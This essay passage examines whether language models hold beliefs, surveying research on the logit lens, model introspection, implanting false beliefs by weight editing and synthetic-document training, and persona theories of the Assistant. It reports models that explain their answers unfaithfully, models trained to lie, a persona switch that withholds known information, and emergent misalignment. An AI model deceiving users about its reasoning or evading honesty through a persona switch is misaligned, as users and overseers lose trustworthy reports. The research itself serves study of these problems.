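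Researchers can also follow an answer as it forms. A language model produces its prediction by applying a fixed calculation to the activations in its last layer. In 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the *logit lens*, which applies the same calculation to earlier layers to show what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there. In 2023 Danny Halawi and colleagues used it on models whose prompts contained wrongly labelled examples. Up to a certain layer, the predictions were right about as often as they were after correct examples. After that layer, they shifted towards the wrong answer.

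This is perhaps the clearest case of an inner state that differs from what the model then prints. It is hard to describe what happened without distinguishing the right answer, which the network had computed, from the answer that fitted the text on the page. Someone who thinks a language model only produces sentences would have no reason to draw that distinction. Still, a half-finished calculation is not always a belief. If Priya gets as far as 40 in a sum and then corrects herself, we wouldn't say she believed the answer was 40.

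Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that researchers can skip reading a model's activations and simply ask it what it believes, because the model only has to produce an answer that suits its training and needn't examine its own activations. There is good evidence that models' accounts of themselves can be wrong. Chalmers cites a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who gave models multiple-choice examples in which the answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for the next question too, and explained their choices without mentioning the pattern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's smaller models added 36 and 59. One set of activations estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one.

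People also give wrong accounts of how they reach their answers, but that is separate from whether they can report what they believe. Models do better at the second task. In an experiment described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers took models trained to lie and asked each one to classify its own statements as truthful or not. Given a random truthful statement and a random lie, a model rated the truthful one higher 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training a model to be honest and using it as the judge raised the figure to 88%, the best result of any technique they tried. But a model could do this by checking the statement against the information it has learned, as it would check anyone else's statement, without any special access to its own state.

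To test for such access, researchers need to know a model's internal state independently of its output. In 2025, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic did this by inserting the state himself. He recorded the activation pattern for a word, added it to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected the injection and named the word in about 20% of trials at the most effective strength, and almost never reported an injection when he had added nothing. It often reported the injection before it had printed the word, so it couldn't have been relying on its own text. In those trials, the report does seem to have come from the state it described. However, Lindsey injected a concept, such as bread, rather than a belief, such as that there was bread.

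## Experiments that implant a belief in a model

Lindsey put the concept of bread into a model's activations. Implanting a whole belief, such as that there is bread in the cupboard, is more ambitious. Philosophers were discussing this decades before anyone could try it on a machine. In *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (1975), Dennett took up the idea that the brain stores beliefs as written sentences. In a later talk, Big Think's *Why We Can't Think Outside the Belief Box*, he tells a story about a surgeon who writes a belief into someone's brain.

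### The brother in Cleveland

A surgeon successfully implants in you the belief that you have an older brother living in Cleveland. When you wake up, someone asks whether you have any siblings. You say that you have an older brother in Cleveland, and they ask his name.

Perhaps you make something up and say that his name is Alfonso, he drives a taxi, and he lives in the suburbs with his wife and two children. People with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, sometimes fill gaps this way. But then the surgeon has implanted far more than one belief, or at least something that produces many.

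Or perhaps you are horrified, because you are an only child and can't think why you said that. In that case, Dennett says, the surgeon never gave you the belief, since it vanished as soon as you thought about it. You might also keep repeating the sentence mechanically, even while saying "I'm an only child". Dennett thinks we would then suspect that something odd had grown in your brain, rather than conclude that you believed you had a brother.

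Dennett concludes that a belief has to be attached to many others, so you can't store one by itself the way you can write any sentence on paper and put it in a drawer. This view is called holism about belief, and he considers any other theory unworkable.

A supporter of inner sentences can dispute part of this. The horrified patient may have believed for a few seconds that she had a brother, then dropped the belief because it conflicted with everything else she remembered. People drop ordinary beliefs this quickly too. If Priya misreads a sign on a shop door and then sees a customer come out with milk, she did briefly believe that the shop was shut. Dennett also chose a claim with unusually many connections to other beliefs. Someone with a brother usually knows his name and remembers growing up with him, but someone who hears that the last speaker of Jedek, a language of the Malay Peninsula,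 has died may be unable to say anything more about it.

### Editing weights and training on documents

Researchers can now try to implant a belief in a language model. One reason to do this is to see how a model behaves when it mistakenly assumes it isn't being tested.

*Weight editing* is the closest thing to the surgeon's operation. Suppose we want a model to say that cakes bake at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of the usual 350°F (about 180°C). An editing program looks for a layer of the network that stores this association. It treats a table of weights there, *W*, as a way of looking things up. The activations for the subject, *k*, go in, and activations that lead the model to print "350°F" come out. The program then calculates a change to the weights, Δ, such that

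$$(W + \Delta)\,k = v_{450} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta\, k_i = 0$$

Here $v_{450}$ is the output that leads to "450°F", and the $k_i$ are the inputs for a large sample of other text. The second equation stops the edit from disturbing what else the model has learned. Engineers usually want this, but a holist will be suspicious of it, since someone who changes her mind about cakes should also change some of her other beliefs.

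*Synthetic document finetuning* changes a model's weights through further training. A language model writes a large collection of documents, such as news stories, textbook chapters and research papers, that all presuppose the claim. The target model is then trained on them. Researchers don't choose which association to change. The method is more like sending Priya to live in a town where every baker, cookbook and oven manual recommends 450°F than like operating on her brain.

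### Twenty-four false claims

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared both methods with putting the claim in the prompt. For each claim, they had another model write 20 persuasive prompts and kept the one that worked best. They mainly used Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights, and implanted one claim at a time.

For each claim, they started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. A single sentence would have left too many questions open, such as whether a year on Earth would be a different length if gravity weakened faster with distance. For weight editing, they broke each description into single-sentence edits.

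They sorted the 24 claims into four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F; gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Events before the model's training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022; Jedek became extinct in March 2022 |
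| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | Syria's government crushed the uprising of December 2024 |

Kansas voters in fact rejected the amendment, and the Syrian government fell. But the model's training data included nothing about events in Syria in December 2024, so the model had no basis for classifying the claim about them as false.

"Egregious" seems harsh on the cake, since the same grade includes the claims that the Berlin Wall was a hoax and that 2 + 2 has different answers in different places. The claim about gravity replaces Newton's law with a slightly different formula:

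$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2} \quad \text{becomes} \quad F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^3}$$

If gravity followed an inverse-cube law, doubling the distance between two objects would divide the force by eight instead of four, and planets couldn't stay in stable orbits. Anyone who believed this law would have to explain why the Earth hasn't fallen into the Sun or drifted away, while someone with a false belief about cakes would have much less to explain.

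### Using the claim elsewhere

Slocum and colleagues first tested *generality*, or whether a model uses the claim when nobody has mentioned it. For the cake claim, they asked the model for a program to run a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The claim affects the estimate only indirectly, because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one.

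Prompting and document training both did well on these tests, but worse with egregious claims in practical tasks such as writing code. One subtle claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When a user asked whether a finance degree should include psychology courses, the document-trained model recommended them and cited Dr Elena Marconi, the invented discoverer of this effect. In another case, the inverse cube law affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

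Weight editing mostly failed, and making more edits for each claim didn't reliably help. One reason is that an edit needs a short subject and a short object. "The amendment passed by 52% to 48%" doesn't specify which amendment, but if the researchers add words to identify it, the edit tends to attach to those words instead.

The scores leave out any answer that the judge found ambiguous, and in the practical tasks the judge had instructions to choose "ambiguous" whenever it was in doubt. A high score therefore needn't mean that a model used the false claim most of the time. Suppose that six answers out of 20 fit the false claim, two fit the true one and 12 are ambiguous. The score would be six out of eight, or 75%, although only 30% of the answers fit the false claim.

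Slocum and colleagues also asked the models direct questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. The training documents were all in English, yet the models gave the implanted answer about as often as when they were asked in English. This is more encouraging than the results from ECLeKTic, but the models in that study had to rely on a fact from a single Wikipedia article, while these had trained on thousands of documents about one claim.

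The variety of the documents also mattered. A model trained on paraphrases of one description answered direct questions about as well as one trained on varied documents, but it used the claim much less in other contexts.

Document training also had the side effect of making models bring up the implanted subject when it was hardly relevant, much like Dennett's parrot. For example, after training on false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for motor neurone disease, a model might mention the drug to someone who had asked about careers in healthcare policy. The researchers reduced this tendency but didn't eliminate it.

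### Holding on to the claim

Someone who is only going along with a claim will usually drop it when asked to be serious. To test *robustness*, Slocum and colleagues told each model that recent training had given it false information, and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. The prompted models often reverted to the true answer, while the document-trained models gave the implanted answer only slightly less often than before.

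In another test, the researchers asked models to find the error in a passage that stated the false claim. A document-trained model quibbled about details of a six-week abortion ban and repeated that the Kansas amendment had passed. A prompted model correctly answered that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment.

Claude 4 Sonnet also argued against the claims over four turns of conversation. Document-trained models usually kept their implanted beliefs and often argued back. In the debate about Kansas, the model explained that high turnout in rural counties had outweighed opposition in suburban areas such as Camden County. It took these details from the researchers' description, but Kansas has no Camden County, and neither the model nor its opponent pointed this out. People also defend their beliefs with details they have read somewhere, and few know the counties of Kansas well enough to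 catch this error.

Longer reasoning made almost no difference. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, beyond which it mostly repeated itself. Once its reasoning favored one side, it switched in at most 10% of cases. On the cake question, its output described 350°F as common advice but still gave 450°F as the answer.

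The result for gravity differed from the one for the cake. The Llama model trained on the false inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when the researchers asked it to criticize a passage that stated it. The two results come from different models and different tests, so they aren't cleanly comparable. But egregious claims were generally the most fragile, and they did badly when a model had to choose between full descriptions of the true world and the false one. The probability the original model assigned to the false answer before training accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between claims on most tests.

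Slocum and colleagues also told an ordinary model to pretend that a claim was true. It answered simple questions accordingly, but did poorly when they asked it to scrutinise its own reasoning, and it gave the false answer much less often when that answer could hurt someone. In both situations, document-trained models were much more likely than the pretending model to keep to subtle claims and claims about events before the end of their training data. This is a good way to tell belief from pretence, because someone who is only pretending to believe a claim won't act on it when doing so would cause real harm.

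Document-trained models often dropped the false claim when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. By Helton's standard, this might suggest that they have beliefs, since a believer should be able to respond to evidence. But for most kinds of claim, a search result stating the false claim swayed the original model about as strongly, though that model had learned the truth. So the models may have been deferring to whatever document they were shown instead of weighing it against what they had already learned.

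### Reading the implanted claim

Slocum and colleagues used truth probes to test internal representation. A probe trained on unrelated statements usually classified an implanted claim as true and the fact it replaced as false, except for the most egregious claims. But the same was true of claims that appeared only in the prompt, and models dropped many of those when challenged. Passing this test may therefore show only that a model is currently using a claim, as it might while writing a story.

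In a harder test, the researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a single smaller model, and also used 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. Without the implanted true claims, a probe could have done well just by detecting which claims came from generated documents. Slocum and colleagues reason that if a probe can still identify an implanted claim as false, the model may in some sense "know" the truth without expressing it.

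The probes caught most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the end of the training data and three of the five about earlier events. The model had been trained only on the implanted version of the later events, so it had little information that could mark those claims as false, much like a reader would if every newspaper misreported last week's election.

If a probe can detect that a belief was implanted, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves it either. The researchers found that such a probe partly tracked whether text was about hypothetical situations and whether it described something normal or unusual. The generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have been detecting their style. When asked whether it had any surprising beliefs, a model also often named the implanted one.

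### Claims placed in the prompt

Document training requires a new round of training for each claim or set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model to treat any claim in a marked part of its prompt as something it already knew. They trained it on documents about many claims, with each claim stated before its documents, and then tested it on new claims. An answer counted as a success only if the model acted on the claim without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the share of successful answers, called the *belief rate*, rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which may have raised the trained models' scores.

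The starting figure was so low partly because of the rule about citing the prompt. In a smaller experiment, the original model acted on the claim in 30% of its answers, but it did so without mentioning the claim's source in only 8%. The rule is debatable, since Priya can say "The paper says the bridge is closed" and believe that it is. But a model that begins an answer with "The provided facts state" sounds more like Robin reading from her worksheet.

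The implanted claims held up poorly under pushback. In one test, a user asked the model whether it was sure, then said that authoritative references stated the opposite. The model stood by the claims more often than the original model, but less often than models trained on documents about one particular claim. Sutradhar and Roger then trained it further by rewarding it for acting on claims without mentioning the prompt. This raised its scores on some tests, including this one, but they warn that the extra training also makes the scores harder to trust, because the model may have learned only to stop mentioning the prompt. The Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, showed no sign that the model was internally marking the claims as false. Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" to mean that a model behaves as if it believes.

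### From ordinary knowledge to belief

Slocum and colleagues use *belief depth* for how far an implanted claim behaves like the facts a model learned in its original training. Someone who concludes from a deep result that the model believes the claim is relying on an argument like this:

1. The implanted claim behaves like the model's ordinary knowledge.
2. The model believes its ordinary knowledge.
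3. So the model believes the implanted claim.

The comparison supports only the first premise. A librarian could slip a false card into a catalogue and no reader could tell it from the others, but the catalogue wouldn't believe any of its cards.

Some of the tests would bear on belief even without the comparison. Dispositionalists think that believing a claim partly consists in doing things like using it to write an oven program or keeping to it when someone might get hurt. The experiments also have an advantage over tests of facts such as the capital of Australia, because the researchers know what they changed. If a model's oven program, recipe and maintenance budget all change afterwards, they can be fairly sure that their change is the reason.

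A holist can read the results as support for Dennett. On this reading, weight editing aims to change only one association, so it produced something like a stored sentence with few connections to anything else. Training on documents worked better because it supplied related details along with the claim, as if it had added Alfonso, his taxi and his family along with the brother. The model that calculated with the inverse cube law and then called it false resembles the only child with a brother in Cleveland, so a holist would deny that it believed the law. A holist might accept that another model believed the Kansas amendment had passed, though it is as hard to say how many connections are enough here as it was with Mrs T. It is also unclear how many of the connections the model made for itself, because the descriptions spelled out many consequences of each claim and it may have learned some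 of them separately.

The theory Dennett was attacking allows a belief box to contain both Newton's law and its rival. A language model might use one or the other depending on the question, as in the fragmented models of belief that Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe. A representationalist can say that the model believed both laws, and that the researchers who edited its weights simply wrote in the wrong place or the wrong code. But the evidence for inner sentences is weak. A probe detects a state that correlates with truth, but it doesn't detect a structure with parts for cakes, ovens and 450°F, or show that the model relies on that state when it writes the oven program.

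Slocum and colleagues put a notice on every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. When asked, the models recognised that the documents were false, yet training on them still implanted all but the egregious claims about as well as it did without the notice. Training a model in conversation to pretend that the claims were true did prevent them from taking hold. It is hard to call this responding to evidence, and a sceptic can say that the model learned only which text tends to follow which. Repetition can affect people in a similar way, since they tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true after hearing it several times.

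The sceptic also has to explain why plausibility matters. The researchers used as many documents about gravity as about Kansas, so we might expect a model that merely absorbed text to absorb both equally well. One answer is that the model had already read far more text stating the correct law of gravity. The subtle claims fit this answer fairly well. The claim that Roman concrete absorbs methane conflicts with what the model has learned about chemistry, but few texts contradict it outright, and models usually failed to find anything wrong with claims of this kind. Someone with well-connected beliefs might have noticed the conflict, although most people who aren't chemists probably wouldn't.

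It is also unclear whether document training removes the old fact or only hides it. A stricter test would be to implant a hundred false claims, retrain the model on the truth about fifty of them, and then ask about the other fifty. If the model answered those correctly too, it had probably retained the true facts even while passing tests for believing the false ones.

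## Whether the believer would be the network or the character it plays

Without retraining, the same language model can give one user the answer that the Earth orbits the Sun and give another, who asks it to speak as Aristotle, the answer that the Sun orbits the Earth. If one person gave both answers in earnest, she would be confused or lying, but two people who gave them would just disagree. So before asking whether the model believes either claim, we need to know how many possible believers there are and which of them gave which answer.

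Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, call this the individuation problem. It arises even for someone who thinks machine beliefs are only a useful fiction, because she still has to decide which answers to explain with the same set of beliefs.

### Candidates for the believer

The main candidates are the model itself, a machine that is running it, a single conversation, and a persona. They differ in how they count contradictions and copies:

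| Believer | The two answers about the Sun | A second copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The model | One believer contradicts itself | Still one believer |
| A machine running the model | One believer may contradict itself, since a machine serves many users | A new believer once a second machine runs it |
| A conversation | Two believers disagree | A new believer with each new conversation |
| A persona | Aristotle disagrees with the usual assistant | Depends on whether the same character in two conversations counts once or twice |

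Chalmers rejects the model as the believer for three reasons, which Beckmann and Butlin set out. A model in this sense is an abstract function, fixed by its architecture and weights, and might never run on any computer. It doesn't change during a conversation. It also behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs fits it, as the two answers about the Sun illustrate.

A machine running the model is a concrete thing, but it doesn't match whatever the user seems to be talking to. A company may process a user's first message in New York and the next in Texas, on machines that are also handling other people's conversations. If each machine were a believer, the user would be talking to several believers without noticing.

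Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we interact with virtual entities tied to the memory thread of a conversation. He credits them with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", terms that leave open whether they have minds. If the company switches Priya to a different model halfway through the conversation, Chalmers would still count one entity. Beckmann and Butlin think the case for counting two, one for each model, is stronger.

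The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks nothing in a conversation lasts long enough to be a believer. The network runs once for each token, and in his view only the transcript and the unchanging weights connect one run with the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also stores results from earlier tokens and uses them later. In a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights, the prediction at token 101 uses 64,000 links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. But anyone with the transcript and the weights could recompute these results, so Birch could answer that storing them is only a faster way of using the transcript.

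Beckmann and Butlin also take personas seriously as candidates for the believer. They think neither a persona within one conversation nor one that belongs to a model as a whole can easily be ruled out. If the believer is a persona within one conversation, a user who tells the model to stop being Aristotle replaces one believer with another.

### Playing a character and realising one

In 2023 Murray Shanahan and two colleagues argued in *Nature* that we should think of a chatbot as role-playing. On their account, the network has learned from its training text how people of many sorts talk, and it continues a conversation as a suitable character would. We can then say that the character claims to believe something, without ourselves ascribing a belief to the network.

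They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object at the start and answers questions about it. A chatbot may say that it has thought of an object, answer the questions consistently and then say the object was a mouse. If we rerun the last step, it may name a different object that also fits its answers, so it apparently had no particular object in mind. Shanahan and his colleagues concluded that the network similarly keeps a range of possible characters and narrows it as the conversation continues, rather than settling on one at the start. In a later paper, Shanahan describes this as playing a distribution of characters at once.

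The example works less well for the question about Australia's capital. A good model will answer Canberra however often we rerun the question, and nearly all the characters it might be playing would agree. The word *role-play* also suggests a contrast between the role and the player's ordinary conduct. If a chatbot is always playing a role, the word no longer distinguishes its answers as Aristotle from its answers as itself.

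Chalmers distinguishes merely playing a role from *realising* it. A shy man who acts confident at a party and is shy again in the taxi home has only played a confident person. If he keeps it up for years, expects people to like him and no longer has to try, he has become one. Similarly, a model that drops Aristotle's astronomy as soon as the user ends the role-play has only played Aristotle, while one that relies on that astronomy whenever it is relevant might have realised a character with Aristotle's quasi-beliefs.

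This allows for the difference between a passing role and a settled one, but leaves open how settled a role has to be. The tests also have to go beyond what the character would say, since a good performance and a realised character produce the same lines. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects instead that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics of conversations and leaves out experience. Someone who thinks beliefs require feelings will agree.

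### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that even a chatbot's usual assistant, its most settled role, is a character. They call this character the Assistant and distinguish it from the network that generates its words. They think it may be unwise to attribute beliefs to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as we do with characters in a story.

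On this view, a network learns to write many characters by predicting text, and each example in its later training serves as evidence about what the Assistant is like. *The persona selection model* describes this as raising the probability of characters who would have given the trained answer and lowering the probability of the others. For a prompt *x* and a trained answer *y*, the rule is

$$P(\text{character} \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, \text{character}) \times P(\text{character})$$

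Researchers trained a model to use old-fashioned names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, claiming that the United States had 38 states. Suppose, for illustration, that the network at first gives a 1% probability to the Assistant being a nineteenth-century character. If such a character would use an old name half the time and a modern character would use one once in a thousand times, a single example raises that probability to about 83%. A network playing the nineteenth-century character would then also claim that there were 38 states, although the training examples were about birds.

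Other research supports the idea that the Assistant is one character among many. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that the main way characters differ in a model's activations corresponds closely to how much they resemble the Assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, pushing a model away from the Assistant end of this scale seems to make it "forget" that it is an AI, and the scale exists before models are trained as assistants. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) found that a trained model could recognise its own writing from a sentence or two, but models without that training could not. It concludes that the model is recognising the Assistant's writing, so if the model has a self, that self is the Assistant.

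Marks and colleagues don't know how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant explains. They describe two extreme views. On one, the network has goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. On the other, it has no goals and runs the Assistant as an operating system runs a program. On a view between these, a simple mechanism chooses which character answers. Suppose a network can write Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to write an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, no character lies, because Bob doesn't know and Alice isn't asked, but the user still doesn't get information that the network has.

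One of their experiments suggests that some of the Assistant's traits appear outside its own lines. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tossed a coin to decide whether to ask for a harmless sum or for help poisoning a city's water. In 88% of cases the network continued the message with the result that led to the sum, and in 1% with the other result. In similar tests, networks not yet trained as assistants usually gave the two results roughly equal chances. The experiment doesn't show whether the preference has become the network's own or the Assistant's traits have leaked into other characters.

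One reader objected, in the comments on *The persona selection model*, that the theory could have explained the opposite results just as well. Training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in other ways, and Marks and colleagues explain this by the sort of person who writes such code. If the model had stayed harmless, they could have said that most insecure code comes from careless people who mean well. One of the team replied that the code in the experiment contained security holes that looked deliberate and that no user had asked for. The reader disputed this but admitted that the bird result was harder to explain away. The reader also asked for surprising predictions made in advance, and that request is still fair.

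The comparison to stories is also imperfect. In the stories, Sherlock Holmes believes many things about footprints, but nobody concludes that a real person held those beliefs. Unlike Holmes, the Assistant can answer a question that no author has considered, and people act on its answers. An interpretationist could take this as a reason to ascribe real beliefs to it. A representationalist would want to know whether anything inside the network changes when the network writes a character with different beliefs.

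### Fifteen characters from the past

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested this with truth probes. It used ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie, Thucydides and Richard Nixon, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, another model wrote 120 false statements that the character would probably have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. A network that classified statements only by whether they are true should treat the two sets alike, even while playing Darwin.

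They made the models take on characters in four ways:

- **Instructions** that describe the character's identity, period, style and knowledge.
- **Examples in the prompt**, which are up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life that never give the name.
- **Ordinary fine-tuning** on 300 answers written in character.
- **Open Character Training**, which trains the model to follow a short statement of the character's voice and outlook, and then to describe itself as that character.

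For comparison, they trained other models on bad medical advice. This produces *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained to behave badly in one area also gives harmful or malicious answers on unrelated topics.

Llama 3.3, the main model, always identified itself as the character when given instructions alone, and did so 98.4% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning. With the examples in the prompt, it did so about half the time on average, and much more often for famous people than for obscure ones.

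Sturgeon and colleagues set the probe's scale so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They also adapted two of Slocum and colleagues' tests of belief depth. After putting a false claim into the model's own half of a conversation, they either challenged it ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.") or asked a question whose answer depended on it. The Llama results were:

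| Training | Change in probe score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Bad medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Instructions and examples also changed the probe's readings very little. After ordinary fine-tuning, claims the characters would have accepted scored 0.43, compared with 0.86 for claims both the characters and modern people accept.

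The rows aren't fully comparable, because the statements differ. Those in the first two rows are about things like the aether. The +0.28 is an average for two kinds of statement, denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible, while the other figures in that row cover 13 kinds. Even so, the effect of medical advice on how a network classified statements about history is striking. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained models to play Ada Lovelace with as many examples as they had used for the medical advice, the medical advice still had the larger effect on the Llama model.

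Playing a character had a small, selective effect. Instructions, examples and ordinary fine-tuning all lowered the probe's scores for every kind of statement, but least for falsehoods the character would have accepted. Only part of this effect came from the character, since unrelated encyclopedia facts in the prompt produced over a third of it in the Llama model.

The network also seems to represent what a character would accept separately from what is true. A probe trained to tell the two sets of falsehoods apart was right 95.2% of the time, and its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's. This fits Levinstein and Herrmann's argument that tracking the truth can help a network predict text.

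### When the probe and the answers disagree

A model fine-tuned to play Darwin will assert that the aether carries light, but the probe still gives the claim a fairly low score. When challenged, the model usually withdraws the claim, often while still talking as Darwin. Perhaps Darwin would have done the same, since the researchers describe him as modest and willing to admit uncertainty. But the fine-tuned models stood by 64.9% of the true claims that their characters would have accepted, so modesty can't be the whole explanation. The probe's scores also helped to predict what the models would do, as the models stood by about 7% of claims with a fairly low score and 27% of claims with a fairly high one.

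The models trained on bad medical advice show a different mismatch. On ordinary facts, such as which country has Paris as its capital, the probe's readings for the Llama model hardly changed, yet these models often stood by false claims about such facts too. The test measures how a model treats words in its own half of the conversation, and a stubborn character will defend them whatever they are. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that the test picked up a general rigidity. This may also partly explain why Open Character Training produced so much loyalty to the claims with less change in the probe's readings.

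The researchers suggest that ordinary role-play selects a character the network can already write, while the medical advice partly changes the network's view of the world. Marks and colleagues would describe the second case as a change of character too. Both accounts could be right, because the medical advice changed the character that answers by default, whereas the fine-tuned models were still told to be Darwin during the tests.

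If so, the probe may be detecting the Assistant's view of the aether, which doesn't change while the network writes Darwin's lines. But researchers have found signs of a truth direction in networks that haven't been trained as assistants, so the direction probably doesn't belong to the Assistant alone. It looks more like information that the network uses for all its characters.

Sturgeon and colleagues warn that the probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is, not whether the model takes it to be true. Outdated science sounds plausible, so it is a hard case for a probe trained on plain facts. They use "belief" as shorthand for what the probes and behavioural tests measure, and don't claim that the models literally believe anything.

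### Actors, pretenders and the self-deceived

An actor playing Aristotle says that the Sun goes round the Earth without believing it. We know this from what he says and does offstage, such as when he helps his daughter with her homework on the planets. The low probe scores are the closest researchers have come to finding similar evidence about a model playing Darwin. But the actor stops acting when he goes home, whereas a network told to stop playing Darwin switches to writing as the Assistant, which may be another part.

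Marks and colleagues point out that an actor playing Hamlet could slip in a plea for higher pay. He could do this because he wants something that Hamlet doesn't. We don't know whether a network wants anything that its characters don't. On the operating-system view it wants nothing at all, so there would be no performer whose real beliefs we could contrast with the character's.

Pretending raises a similar difficulty. A child who holds a banana to her ear and pretends to call her grandmother knows that it is a banana. She keeps the game separate from what she believes, much as the network seems to keep Darwin's opinions separate from the facts. But she also knows that she is pretending, whereas the probes don't show that the network represents Darwin's lines as pretence. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, defends a version of the view that users are the ones pretending, which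 Williams and Bayne found unsatisfactory. Even if he is right about users, his view doesn't explain the network's internal states.

Self-deception looks like the closest human case, because one person seems to hold both views. A man may insist that his business is doing well but leave every letter from the bank unopened, because he suspects what is in them and would be upset to read them. Nothing in the experiments suggests that a network playing Darwin avoids modern physics because it would rather not know. If Alice and Bob are separate believers, nobody is deceiving himself about the Olympics either, since Bob has never heard who won. To call this self-deception, we would first have to show that the two characters and the network are a single believer, which is the question we started with.
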